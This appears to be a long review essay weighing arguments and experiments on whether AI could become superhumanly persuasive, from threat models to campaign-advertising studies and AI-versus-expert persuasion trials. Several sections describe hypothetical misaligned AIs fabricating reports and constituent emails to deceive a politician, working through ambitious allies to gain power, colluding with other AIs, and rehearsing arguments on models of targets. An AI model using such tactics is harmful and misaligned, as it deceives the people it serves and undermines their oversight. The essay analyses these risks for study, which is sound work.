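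The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose ten great persuaders can each win over 10% of the population. If each appeals to a different 10%, an AI that had all their skills and knew which to use on whom could win over everyone. If they all appeal to the same gullible 10%, the AI would do no better than any one of them. Real audiences probably overlap in part, which would put the AI somewhere in between.

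These people's persuasiveness also depends partly on things an AI could not learn. Bismarck had the Prussian army. Swift's influence over her fans rests on their years of affection for her, which an AI that learned to talk like her would not have. Charles Manson, who comes up often in these discussions, controlled his followers partly through drugs. An AI could build its own fame, trust or resources, but doing so would take longer than a conversation.

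Alexander then questions whether the best human persuaders mark the limit of persuasion. If charisma follows a bell curve, as athletic ability does, then Clinton stands out for the same reason as the sprinter Usain Bolt, which is that about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average. Bolt is far slower than the physical speed limit, the speed of light. If the limit were 15 miles an hour, many runners would be bunched just below it. We don't see great persuaders bunched together, so Alexander concludes that they are probably not near the limit.

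This argument depends on an untested assumption about the shape of the curve. We know how running speeds are distributed because people have timed runners, but nobody has measured charisma on a comparable scale, so nobody knows whether the best persuaders are bunched together. Persuasion also differs from running because it depends on the listener as well as the persuader, and some critics argue that listeners limit how persuasive anyone can be. Alexander and his colleagues only "weakly" predicted that superpersuasion is possible, and he says that their scenario would change little without it.

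Another argument is about rehearsal:

1. An AI could build a model of its target from the target's messages, posts and past choices.
2. It could try thousands of arguments on the model without alarming the real person.
3. What works on the model also tends to work on the person.
4. Therefore the AI could arrive with an argument that it has already tested on that individual.

The case depends on the third premise, but the model of the person doesn't have to be very good. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 arguments on the model, where their persuasive power follows a bell curve, and uses the one that scores highest. The top score is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The expected gain in real persuasive power is 3.2 times the correlation between scores on the model and results with the real person. The chosen argument should therefore be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average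 if the correlation is 0.5, about 0.3 better if it is only 0.1, and no better if there is no correlation.

The gain also depends on how much arguments differ in persuasiveness. If the standard deviation across arguments is two percentage points of attitude change, the gain is about three points with the better model and well under one with the worse. Present-day systems seem close to useless for this, since the language models that Pohl and colleagues tested failed to predict which comments would convince people, but a superintelligence might do far better.

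The argument from scale needs fewer assumptions. A human persuader gets tired and can hold only one serious conversation at a time, while an AI can run many copies and never loses patience. A million half-hour conversations would take one person working 2,000 hours a year 250 years, but an AI with enough computers could finish them in an afternoon. If it succeeded with only one person in 10,000, it would still persuade 100 people.

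The copies could also keep secrets better than a human organisation. Bostrom notes that an AI's parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees to inform on it. Outsiders know about the Internet Research Agency's quotas partly because former employees talked.

But contacting many people doesn't ensure that the AI can persuade a particular person, such as the one engineer with the right password. It also gives the AI's targets a million chances to notice something wrong and report it. The argument depends most on people being willing to keep listening to a persuader that is contacting everybody. It supports the claim that an AI could always find *someone* to do what it wants, which is all that some takeover stories require, but it offers little support for the claim that the AI could persuade anyone it chose.

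### Working through ambitious people

The modest version starts closer to what AI can already do. In a June 2026 study that Clark described, AI was more persuasive than expert humans, so a small edge is no longer speculative. Supporters of this version try to show how such an edge could lead to great power.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on AI and political power, proposes that an AI would work through people. It would help several ambitious politicians, then put more effort into those who were making progress. It would not have to persuade a whole nation itself, because its allies would do that in their own names. People have taken over countries before, and the essay argues that an AI that could advise such a person well could do so by proxy.

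The writer responds to two objections from a debate about whether people can be hacked. One is that even dictators never fully control their countries, since other people and institutions limit what they can do. The writer replies that Stalin still had enough control to order the construction of an atomic bomb, and that an AI that wanted factories or weapons would need no more power than that.

The other objection is that dictators mostly got lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The essay answers that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one, and that AI itself may cause one by putting many people out of work. It also notes that Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before they took power. Few people have such explicit ambitions, but successful dictators often do, so the writer infers that deliberate effort must matter. That seems right,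 although it does not tell us how much it matters. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and there is no record of how many forgotten revolutionaries planned as carefully as Lenin.

The writer thinks the heads of AI companies would be the first targets. They already expect AI to turn out well, and like most people they are inclined to think well of what they have made. An AI that won over one of them would gain influence over widely used coding software and a chatbot with an enormous audience. As evidence that people will act on an AI's behalf, the writer cites chatbot users who have developed delusions, but accepts that these users are probably more vulnerable than most people.

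One commenter imagined a less grand scenario, in which a likeable but not especially brilliant AI brings together a handful of capable, dissatisfied people. They can trust one another because each of them trusts the AI. The commenter thought five such people with different skills could achieve a great deal, because one person rarely has all the skills a political or online campaign needs. The AI would mainly coordinate them and would barely have to change anyone's mind. The IRA recruited its rally organisers in much the same way.

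The argument depends most on the AI keeping control of its allies once they have power. Politicians often disappoint the people who put them in office. The German conservatives who helped to make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to manage him, and soon found that they couldn't. An AI might keep its hold by remaining useful, or by watching its allies more closely than any human patron could. But a ruler who controlled an army and the electricity supply would have ways to resist it. The writer presents this path to an AI takeover as a minimum case, to show that even slight superiority at persuasion could be enough, and doesn't regard it as the most likely path.

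### The adviser who is nearly always right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that AI persuasion would depend on trust, rather than on a sales pitch as people usually imagine. It predicts that people will consult AIs because the advice is good, and that they will be right to trust it almost every time. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could use that trust to pass off a few falsehoods among thousands of true statements.

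The post's main example is a busy politician whose AI aims to convince her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She has learned to listen to the AI because, when she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapsed.

Over a month, the evidence against the adviser builds up. The AI tells the politician about its concerns. Her chief of staff mentions that the man has hardly been at work. An AI fabricates a think-tank report criticising his foreign policy advice. She gets emails from constituents, some of them fake, demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. She does the responsible thing and asks the AI for the case in his defence, and it gives her the weakest arguments it can find. The writer thinks that in many such cases the politician would never suspect a lie, because the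 AI has often told her surprising things that turned out to be true.

Probability theory shows why apparent agreement between sources matters so much. Suppose the politician starts with odds of 1 to 50 that her adviser is disloyal. She receives six reports, each three times as likely to reach her if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, she should multiply the odds by three for each report, which gives 729 to 50, or a probability of about 94%. If all six come from one source, they count as only one report, and the odds should be 3 to 50, or a probability of about 6%. The AI can fool a careful reasoner just by hiding that all six came from it.

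The post goes through the things that lead people to believe a claim, and argues that most of them would favour the AI.

| What makes people believe something | How a deceptive AI could benefit |
|---|---|
| The source has been right and useful before | The AI has a long record of good advice |
| People around them believe it | The AI advises those people too |
| An authority says it | People increasingly treat the AI as an authority |
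| They keep hearing it | The AI talks to them every day, and others repeat its claims |
| Believing it would make them richer or more powerful | The AI can present a request as good for the user, though the writer doubts that this would always work |
| It fits their identity and existing beliefs, or comforts them | The AI knows them well and can frame the claim to suit |
| They have seen evidence | The AI can select evidence, or invent it if nobody checks |
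| They have made an effort to find the truth | This is the hardest to exploit, but the writer expects few officials to make the effort |

Few of these advantages require eloquence, so this argument is very different from the one based on the AI-box experiment. The Internet Research Agency's "Army of Jesus" page used a crude form of the same method.

One objection is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The writer replies that adoption is already under way, citing the announcement in January 2026 by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The writer thinks their interests will favour trusting the AI, because a politician who double-checks everything will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't.

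Finally, some people expect the truth to come out. The writer doubts it, since the AI would also filter and summarise what the politician reads, and cites tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The example is a poor match because the executives made money from their belief, while the politician stands to lose a loyal adviser if she is wrong. A competing AI might expose the lie, but it could also collude with the first or never see the evidence. The politician might also dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make.

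The post acknowledges that its assumptions are pessimistic. It assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people, that its makers have failed to train this out of it, that different AIs may work together, and that nobody has taken precautions. It considers AIs that are better than people at every job that can be done remotely. It claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

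In the comment thread *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, a reader asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that human advisers would not have anyway. The writer had no particular guesses, but suggested that many small decisions could add up to a catastrophe, and that a few, such as turning a leader against the right adviser, might matter a lot. The reader accepted this after concluding that the writer had more capable AIs in mind. The answer is fair, but it doesn't explain how wrongly dismissing an adviser would lead to disaster, when leaders have always dismissed good advisers on bad evidence.

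The argument depends most on the politician having no easy way to check a claim without relying on the AI. A thousand correct answers are good evidence that an AI is knowledgeable but much weaker evidence that it is honest, because a deceptive AI would also answer correctly until it had a reason to lie. The politician could still phone a few of the constituents who wrote to her, or talk frankly with the adviser himself. Such checks make manipulation much harder, but if people stop making them because the AI is nearly always right, it might not need to be unusually persuasive to manipulate them.

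### Persuasion tools in human hands

Both of those arguments assume an AI with aims of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, argued in 2020 that even an AI without such aims could do great harm if people used it to persuade others for their own ends.

He described tools that would analyse audiences and help design propaganda for them, as political campaigns already do, and others that would choose what people see in their news feeds. Chatbots that companies had trained to keep users talking could later promote an ideology. A "coach" would read a person's past conversations and advise someone else on what to say to them. The closest equivalent to a software exploit would be an input that makes a target switch sides at once, but he presumed that such inputs would work only on other AIs, which an attacker can copy and experiment on.

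Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect such tools to improve. Language models were advancing quickly, and they made it easy to measure traits such as a person's ideology, which developers could then train a system to change. Older propagandists had to wait a long time for vague signs of success, while a tool with millions of conversations could learn from them constantly. He also argued that small improvements would matter, because they compound. If each new believer in one message wins over 10% more people than each new believer in a rival message, the first message will be gaining about 2.6 times as many believers as its rival after ten rounds of sharing, and nearly seven times as many after twenty.

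He thought the main result would be stronger ideologies. Groups would use the tools to keep their members loyal as well as to recruit new ones. The largest groups would have the most money and data, and therefore the best tools, so the world might end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies. He worried that this would make wars and revolutions more likely. It could also leave societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of controlling AI, when they most needed that ability.

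Kokotajlo called all this speculation and did not predict mass insanity. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would get worse, but not enormously. He gave about a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than making AI systems safe in the usual sense.

This argument requires the fewest assumptions of any for the worried view. There only need to be people who want to influence others, and the events of 2016 showed that there are many. The AI need not be superintelligent or disloyal. The argument depends most on the tools improving faster than people's defences. If every side had equally good tools, the side with the truth might even gain an advantage. Kokotajlo considered this possible but unlikely, because he thought public reasoning had got worse during two decades of widespread internet use. A commenter was more hopeful, suggesting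 that a few groups tend to dominate a new medium at first and that its content becomes more truthful as other voices join. Kokotajlo replied that almost the whole world was already on social media, and asked when the more reasonable voices would arrive.

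## The case that people are hard to manipulate

Sceptics accept that propaganda and confidence tricks sometimes work, but they doubt that a much more intelligent persuader would do much better than people already do.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, suspects that persuasion has a fairly low ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a very low one. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at it, because perfect play always leads to a draw and a child can learn it. The ceiling in chess is much higher. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. The skills in which a few experts dominate everybody else, such as chess and mathematics, tend to have clear rules, objective measures of success and little luck. Persuasion has no clear rules or objective measures of success, luck plays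 a larger part, and the other person may be trying to resist.

He also argues that history offers no clear case of extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, unlike a chess champion who beats one opponent after another, so each politician may have been the right person at the right moment. Hypnotists succeed mainly with people who want the hypnosis to work. Salespeople benefit from training, but past a fairly low level their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

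Few people could pass the historical test even if extraordinary talent existed, because someone who takes power in one country rarely gets to start again as an unknown in another. One reader suggested Lyndon Johnson, who is a good counterexample because he spent years in the Senate winning votes from colleagues one at a time. If salespeople succeed mainly by making many attempts, that favours an AI, which can make far more.

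Another reader thought AI could be only slightly better at mass persuasion but much better at persuading individuals. A speech has to suit everyone who hears it, whereas an AI could read everything a person had posted online and tailor its replies to that person. A third imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes in private with each voter and keeps volunteering opinions that the voter already holds.

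The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument about cults. An AI might match L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but nostalgebraist doubted that any AI could found a "super-cult" that appealed to people who would never normally join a cult.

Scott Alexander answered that anyone who thinks the most extreme case on record is the limit should have to show why. An ancient Athenian might have thought nothing could be colder than an Athenian winter. Physicists found the real limit, absolute zero, through theory and experiment, and nobody has done the equivalent for persuasion. Alexander also thinks Hubbard only seems to be the limit because we stop using the word "cult" for anything more successful. Hitler joined a party with 55 members in 1919 and ruled Germany by 1933. Muhammad, whom Alexander does not accuse of manipulating anyone, began by converting his family and friends and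 ruled Arabia by the time he died.

Alexander is right that Hubbard doesn't mark the limit of persuasion, but Hitler's career also gives the sceptics some support. His party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Growth in Hitler's own persuasiveness can't alone explain so large a rise. In both of Alexander's examples, followers did much of the persuading, over many years. The examples show how far a movement can spread, but they are weak evidence of whether one speaker could win over a determined opponent in a conversation.

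### How people decide what to believe

Even if persuasive skill has no upper limit, listeners may have defences that it can't overcome. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the fullest case for this in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He begins by arguing that if believing one another had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves can lose their sight. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to help them find something, whereas humans depend on what others tell them. Mercier argues that we could become so open only because we also became good at checking what we're told.

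He described how the checking works in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. People first compare a claim with what they already believe. If someone tells you there is an elephant in your garden, you will probably reject the claim at once. You can still come to accept a claim that fails this test if the speaker gives an argument you can judge for yourself, or if you trust the speaker. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell you. You might trust your brother with your house keys but not when he advises you to fold in a poker game against him.

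Mercier thinks these defences make people too stubborn more often than too gullible. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's estimate, they move only about a third of the way towards it on average. Tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, which is the opposite of what the idea of brainwashing would predict. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them study Mao, but converted hardly any. The famous claim that hidden messages in films could make audiences buy Coca-Cola was made up.

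Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they merely profess. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet. But people who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 often say so in public, without apparent fear of the CIA. A persuader who gets someone to profess a strange belief may therefore gain little control over them.

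*Book Review*, a post on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people resist new ideas by default, but its writer thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception can work. Mercier says that overcoming this resistance takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments." That is much more reassuring about strangers and advertisers than about an AI adviser that has been right a thousand times, because such an adviser would already have the trust and the demonstrated expertise.

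Andrew Maynard challenges this view more directly in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026). He suggests that chatbots may not make people wary, even when nobody designed them to deceive. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, and one who patiently helps a stranger usually cares. A chatbot produces fluent, patient answers with almost no effort, so these qualities are much weaker evidence of thought or care. Chatbots also have no obvious motive. Customers are careful with a salesman because they know he earns a commission, but someone asking a chatbot for help may not think of it as a persuader.

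When users ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or a source is reliable, they let it do the checking and make little use of the defences that Mercier describes. Maynard speculates that clever people may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are more confident that they would notice a problem.

Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Experiments support some parts of it, including some in which people found fluent statements truer even after being warned about the effect. But he expects the problem to shrink when people know that an AI may mislead them, face an important decision, know the subject well or compare several sources. A guard at an AI laboratory would meet most of these conditions, while someone casually asking about a new tax might meet none.

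The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. Mercier mostly discusses claims that contradict what people already believe, while Maynard worries most about cases where people have no firm view and nothing prompts them to doubt. If both are right, it would be hard for an AI to convert a committed socialist to free-market economics, but much easier to influence her preference between two local candidates she doesn't know.

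### The poor record of mass persuasion

Political campaigns offer a good test of these ideas because they spend enormous sums on persuasion and researchers can measure the results. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people, run over 29 weeks in 2016, that tested 49 advertisements from that year's US presidential campaign. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch one or two campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement, and then asked what they thought of the candidates.

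On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found little sign that these averages hid large effects on particular groups. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly. The largest effect in the intended direction, according to the paper's later *Errata*, was 0.43 points. One result in early May was nearly 0.5 points in the opposite direction. With so many experiments, chance alone would produce a few results that looked large.

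In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) put their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on whom Americans vote for in general elections at zero. They combined 40 earlier field experiments, mostly on methods such as letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, with nine of their own on doorstep conversations. They were less sure about television and online advertising, on which they had less evidence. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a field experiment with online advertisements, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the vote.

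Kalla and Broockman explain their result by noting that by election day, voters have heard both sides for months and most can use the party label to decide how to vote. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Contact many months before a general election also worked at first, but the effect faded before anyone voted.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a clever message can easily change a nation's opinions. Researchers likewise found no effect from Russian tweets in 2016, and eight weeks of covert AI persuasion barely moved opinion in a 2026 field experiment. The fact that an AI can hold a conversation, unlike an advertisement, is not a strong reason to dismiss these results, because Kalla and Broockman's canvassers held conversations too.

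However, a presidential election is about the hardest setting in which to persuade anyone. A scammer seeking a password doesn't have to overcome lifelong party loyalty or compete with an opposing campaign. Small effects can also matter. An effect of 0.7 points, if it were real and lasted until election day, would be larger than the swing from Trump to Clinton needed to reverse the 2016 result. Coppock and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that showed hundreds of thousands, so they can't say what a whole campaign achieves.

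One of Kalla and Broockman's exceptions is particularly relevant to AI. The canvassing organisation they worked with ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voter were open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. In one state, Kalla and Broockman report, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The gain came from choosing voters better rather than from more eloquent canvassing. An AI that could run such tests cheaply might find many more persuadable people.

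### How societies push back

Anyone who tries to influence a society will meet people who want the opposite. Opposing candidates answer a politician's claims, journalists check them, and courts and regulators can punish fraud. An AI that began to gain power would also face rivals who wanted that power themselves, some with AIs of their own. This opposition is the main reason to think taking over a country is harder than taking over a computer.

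Mercier expects competition to cancel out most of what AI could add to persuasion, because neither side gains an advantage if AI makes every article more engaging. He also thinks attention is scarcer than persuasive writing. The internet already holds more articles on every subject than anyone will read, so another thousand would have almost no readers.

Mercier also expects people to adapt. Forgers could fake photographs convincingly long before AI, yet people still believe a picture in a newspaper they trust, because the newspaper would suffer if the picture turned out to be fake. He agreed with his interviewer that if trusted sources disappeared and anyone could produce a convincing video, people would probably become stubborn and indifferent and keep the opinions they already had, rather than change their minds in large numbers.

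People may not learn to resist AI manipulation quickly enough. They did learn to distrust advertising, but Maynard notes that this took much of the twentieth century, and AI systems change every few months. He also doubts that people will always get the feedback they need to learn, since they never notice many of an AI's mistakes. And people who protect themselves by refusing to change their minds will also ignore true warnings.

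Rivals can also rebut only the claims they know about. When a candidate broadcasts a false claim, the opposing campaign hears it and can reply the same day. If a chatbot made the same claim in a million private conversations, the opposing campaign might not find out for months, and wouldn't know who had heard it.

Attention may not protect people from chatbots either, because users start those conversations themselves. Mercier acknowledged in the interview that he knew little about language models, but some of what he said supports the worry that AI could manipulate people. He thought the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections. He also cited an experiment in which twenty-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small but measurable effect. He saw no way to hold either kind of conversation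 with large numbers of people, but an AI could, if people were willing to talk to it for long enough.

Mercier's optimism also depends on a free press. He thinks Russia's government has maintained support for its invasion of Ukraine mainly by keeping out foreign media. A government that controlled both the news and the chatbots would have removed many of the competing sources of information that his argument relies on.

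### The difficulty of training a persuader

A model learning to program can test its work in seconds, so it can practise millions of times. Chess programs can learn even more simply by playing against themselves. But testing whether an argument persuades people requires trying it on them, which is slow and expensive, and people vary a great deal.

In the survey on road tolls described earlier, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 28 points. If one argument for the toll were truly one point better than another, a developer would need to test each argument on a separate group of about 12,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At ten minutes a person, that is about 4,100 hours of conversation. Learning whether either argument still has an effect months later would take even longer.

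Developers can reduce this difficulty by collecting thousands of conversations from survey experiments, recording how far each person's opinion moved, and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict that movement from the text. The reward model will often be wrong about individuals, but each prediction takes very little computation, so developers can train the persuasive model against it as often as they train a programming model against tests. Researchers have already trained persuasive models in this way, with some success.

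A reward model trained on survey data can only reflect what the surveys measured, which is usually what people say immediately after a conversation. If Mercier is right that people profess many beliefs they don't act on, a model trained with it could become very good at changing survey answers without gaining much influence over behaviour. It might also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, producing arguments that score well but don't persuade real people.

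Political campaigns have shown how much testing can achieve. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that mostly Democratic campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advertisement. The average effects were again small, but some advertisements worked noticeably better than others. The last column below shows the effect a campaign could expect from the best of ten advertisements, if their true effects followed a bell curve and its tests correctly identified the best one.

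| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between advertisements | Expected effect of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, races below president | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 2020, races below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

Even with noisy feedback, a campaign could make its advertising up to twice as effective. The researchers calculated that spending more than a tenth of an advertising budget on tests might be worthwhile. They measured these effects right after people watched the ads, and expect them to be much smaller in a real campaign.

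Testing advertisements clearly helps, but choosing the best of ten made by people still moves only a few voters in a hundred. Hewitt and colleagues also found that common theories of persuasion, such as those about negative messages or emotional appeals, predicted very little. What worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. A reward model trained during one election might therefore be a poor guide to the next, and its developers would have to keep paying for new experiments.

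### The view that scale matters more than skill

Hewitt and colleagues concluded that testing advertisements mainly benefits rich campaigns, because only they can afford to show the winning one to millions of people. Some writers agree with the sceptics that AI may never be much more persuasive than people, but have a similar worry that it could still do serious harm.

In *Sophistry on steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) rejects the prediction that AI will become "hyper-persuasive", partly because he accepts Mercier's account of how people defend themselves. But he is concerned about the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments from which a society forms its opinions, even if AI systems give people only genuine arguments and no lies. People need to hear good arguments on several sides of a question, and few can think of all of them on their own. Writing and spreading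 arguments used to take a lot of human work. An AI can produce huge numbers of them in minutes, but only a few organisations can afford to build and run the most capable systems, so they could come to dominate the supply.

Suppose there are ten good arguments for rent control and ten against it, and a popular chatbot tells its users only the ten for it. The chatbot has told no lies, and each user may weigh the arguments carefully, but most users will probably end up supporting rent control. None of Mercier's defences would give them much reason to be suspicious.

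Mercier's point about attention weakens part of this view. Producing a million arguments achieves little if nobody reads them, so quantity alone may not be very dangerous. The concern about control is stronger. A company that runs a chatbot people already consult doesn't need to flood the internet, because it can decide which arguments its users see.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is nowhere near able to swing elections. He compares fears that it could to those about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed it could target voters using their personal data. Later research largely debunked the firm's supposed powers. Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, but researchers paid the participants to talk to them, and people may not listen as patiently at home.

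Simon worries more about trust. Many people already expect AI to make the news and government worse. If newspapers, officials and politicians use it carelessly, people may trust them less, even if nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Simon doesn't show that AI has caused such a loss of trust, and in many countries trust was already low or falling. But AI wouldn't have to be persuasive to cause the harm he describes, because people could stop believing in a fair election merely because they thought politicians had used AI to rig it. Exaggerated warnings about AI manipulation could therefore contribute to the loss of trust.

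## Whether AI persuades better than skilled people

Researchers were comparing AI with human persuaders before chatbots could converse well. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 experiments on 53,977 people and found that AI agents, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, were about as persuasive as humans overall.

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) gave 4,829 Americans short messages on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 changed minds about as well as messages written by members of the public. The experiments took place in late 2022, according to Stanford Sociology. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* compared messages by GPT-4 and human experts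 in tests on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' overall and were more persuasive on some issues.

### Conversations with amateurs

A writer who sends only one message can't answer objections. Two experiments published in 2025 instead tested AI against human persuaders in live conversation, but the humans in both were amateurs.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 ten-minute debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the details,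 it had no clear lead over them.

The paper originally said this showed that personal details gave GPT-4 its advantage, but in an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers reported a calculation error and accepted that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details could be due to chance. GPT-4's lead over people stands, except on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, where the result was too uncertain to show a lead. GPT-4 did this well even though its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

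For the other experiment, described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money if they persuaded a quiz taker to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For some quiz takers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the persuading instead.

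When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. Claude's lead was greatest for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. That fell to 62% when a human argued for wrong answers and 55% when Claude did.

But people grew wary of Claude. Its lead over human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about four on the tenth. When Claude pushed a wrong answer on someone who was confident of the right one, that person followed its advice less often afterwards. This did not happen with human persuaders. A second model, the Chinese DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over the human persuaders, though it was better at misleading people.

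By the end of 2025, AI seemed to be level with amateurs or somewhat ahead of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans differed in persuasiveness by an average of only 0.02 standard deviations. This average is a poor guide to what models could do by late 2025, because results varied greatly between studies and four of the seven tested only single messages. Three of those four used models from the GPT-3 generation.

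That December, the political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) wrote in a *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, that AI was "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue." She was discussing two large studies in which conversations with the best models moved political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Her judgement was reasonable, but neither study had tested human persuaders in the same conversations, so nobody yet knew how far an expert would have moved opinions.

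### The contest with experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Three of the experiments measured changes in attitude, and the fourth measured donations to charity, where AI also beat professionals.

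In the attitude experiments, each participant, recruited through Prolific, first rated one of ten UK policy positions on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at that moment, or a comparison chat in which an AI discussed something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns typing, and the participant could end the conversation after the second turn. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The participant then rated the policy again.

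To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round online persuasion tournament and invited the winners. They also recruited debaters who had competed at world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead over them |
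|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from Prolific | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who had come through four rounds of competition | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, who each held about five practice conversations | 4.6 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training against the AI | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues a week ahead | 5.9 points |

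The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points relative to the comparison chat, so AI had nearly twice their effect. The elite debaters outperformed random members of the public by about 3.6 points, and AI outperformed the debaters by more than that.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. According to Clark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest.

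Relying on facts instead of listening or telling stories does not seem to explain why the humans lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts. AI still led by 6.0 points when compared with only these conversations, which were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied on facts.

No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ability within each group of persuaders typically had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If ability follows a bell curve, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above the average debater to match the AI. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

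Scott Alexander argues that the best human persuaders are probably not near the limit of persuasion, because we don't see them bunched together. In this experiment the human persuaders were bunched together, yet the AI was well above them. Bunching is therefore weak evidence of a limit on persuasion itself, since it may only reflect a limit that all the humans shared.

### Holding the AI to human speed

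That limit seems to have been how fast a person can write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to improve the humans and slow down the AI. They gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The debaters could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

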